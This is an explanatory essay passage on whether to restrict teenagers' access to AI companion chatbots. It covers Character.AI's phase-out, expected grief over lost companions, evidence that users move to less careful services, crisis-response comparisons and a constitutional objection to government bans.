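Losing a companion can hurt, and Character.AI gave its teenagers less than four weeks to part with theirs. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites research in which active Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. Only the loss of a pet ranked higher. Those users were not teenagers on Character.AI, and expected grief may differ from actual grief, but the finding supports ending access gradually, with human help available.

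Nobody outside the industry appears to know where those teenagers went. Research on laws requiring age checks for pornography sites suggests that some would have moved to other services. In 2025 David Lang and colleagues studied Google searches in US states with these laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The figures include adults, and people may replace a website more easily than a character they have talked to for months.

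In tests with simulated teenagers in crisis, general-purpose assistants responded appropriately far more often than companion apps. A teenager who left Character.AI for ChatGPT might therefore get better help in a crisis, but one who left ChatGPT for an obscure companion app would probably get worse help. A ban that covers only well-known products could push the most determined users towards the least careful companies.

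Bans that are easy to evade can also leave the children who get around them with less protection. A 16-year-old who enters a false age to use Claude gets a product designed for adults, with no parent to alert. A teenage version of a chatbot gives teenagers a reason to be honest about their age, unless it is so restricted that they would rather lie.

A government ban also faces a constitutional objection that doesn't apply to Character.AI's own decision. American children have free speech rights, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors after the state failed to show that the games caused harm. Defenders of a chatbot ban can point to trials showing that a friendly chatbot increases attachment, but those trials studied adults, and none measured suicide.
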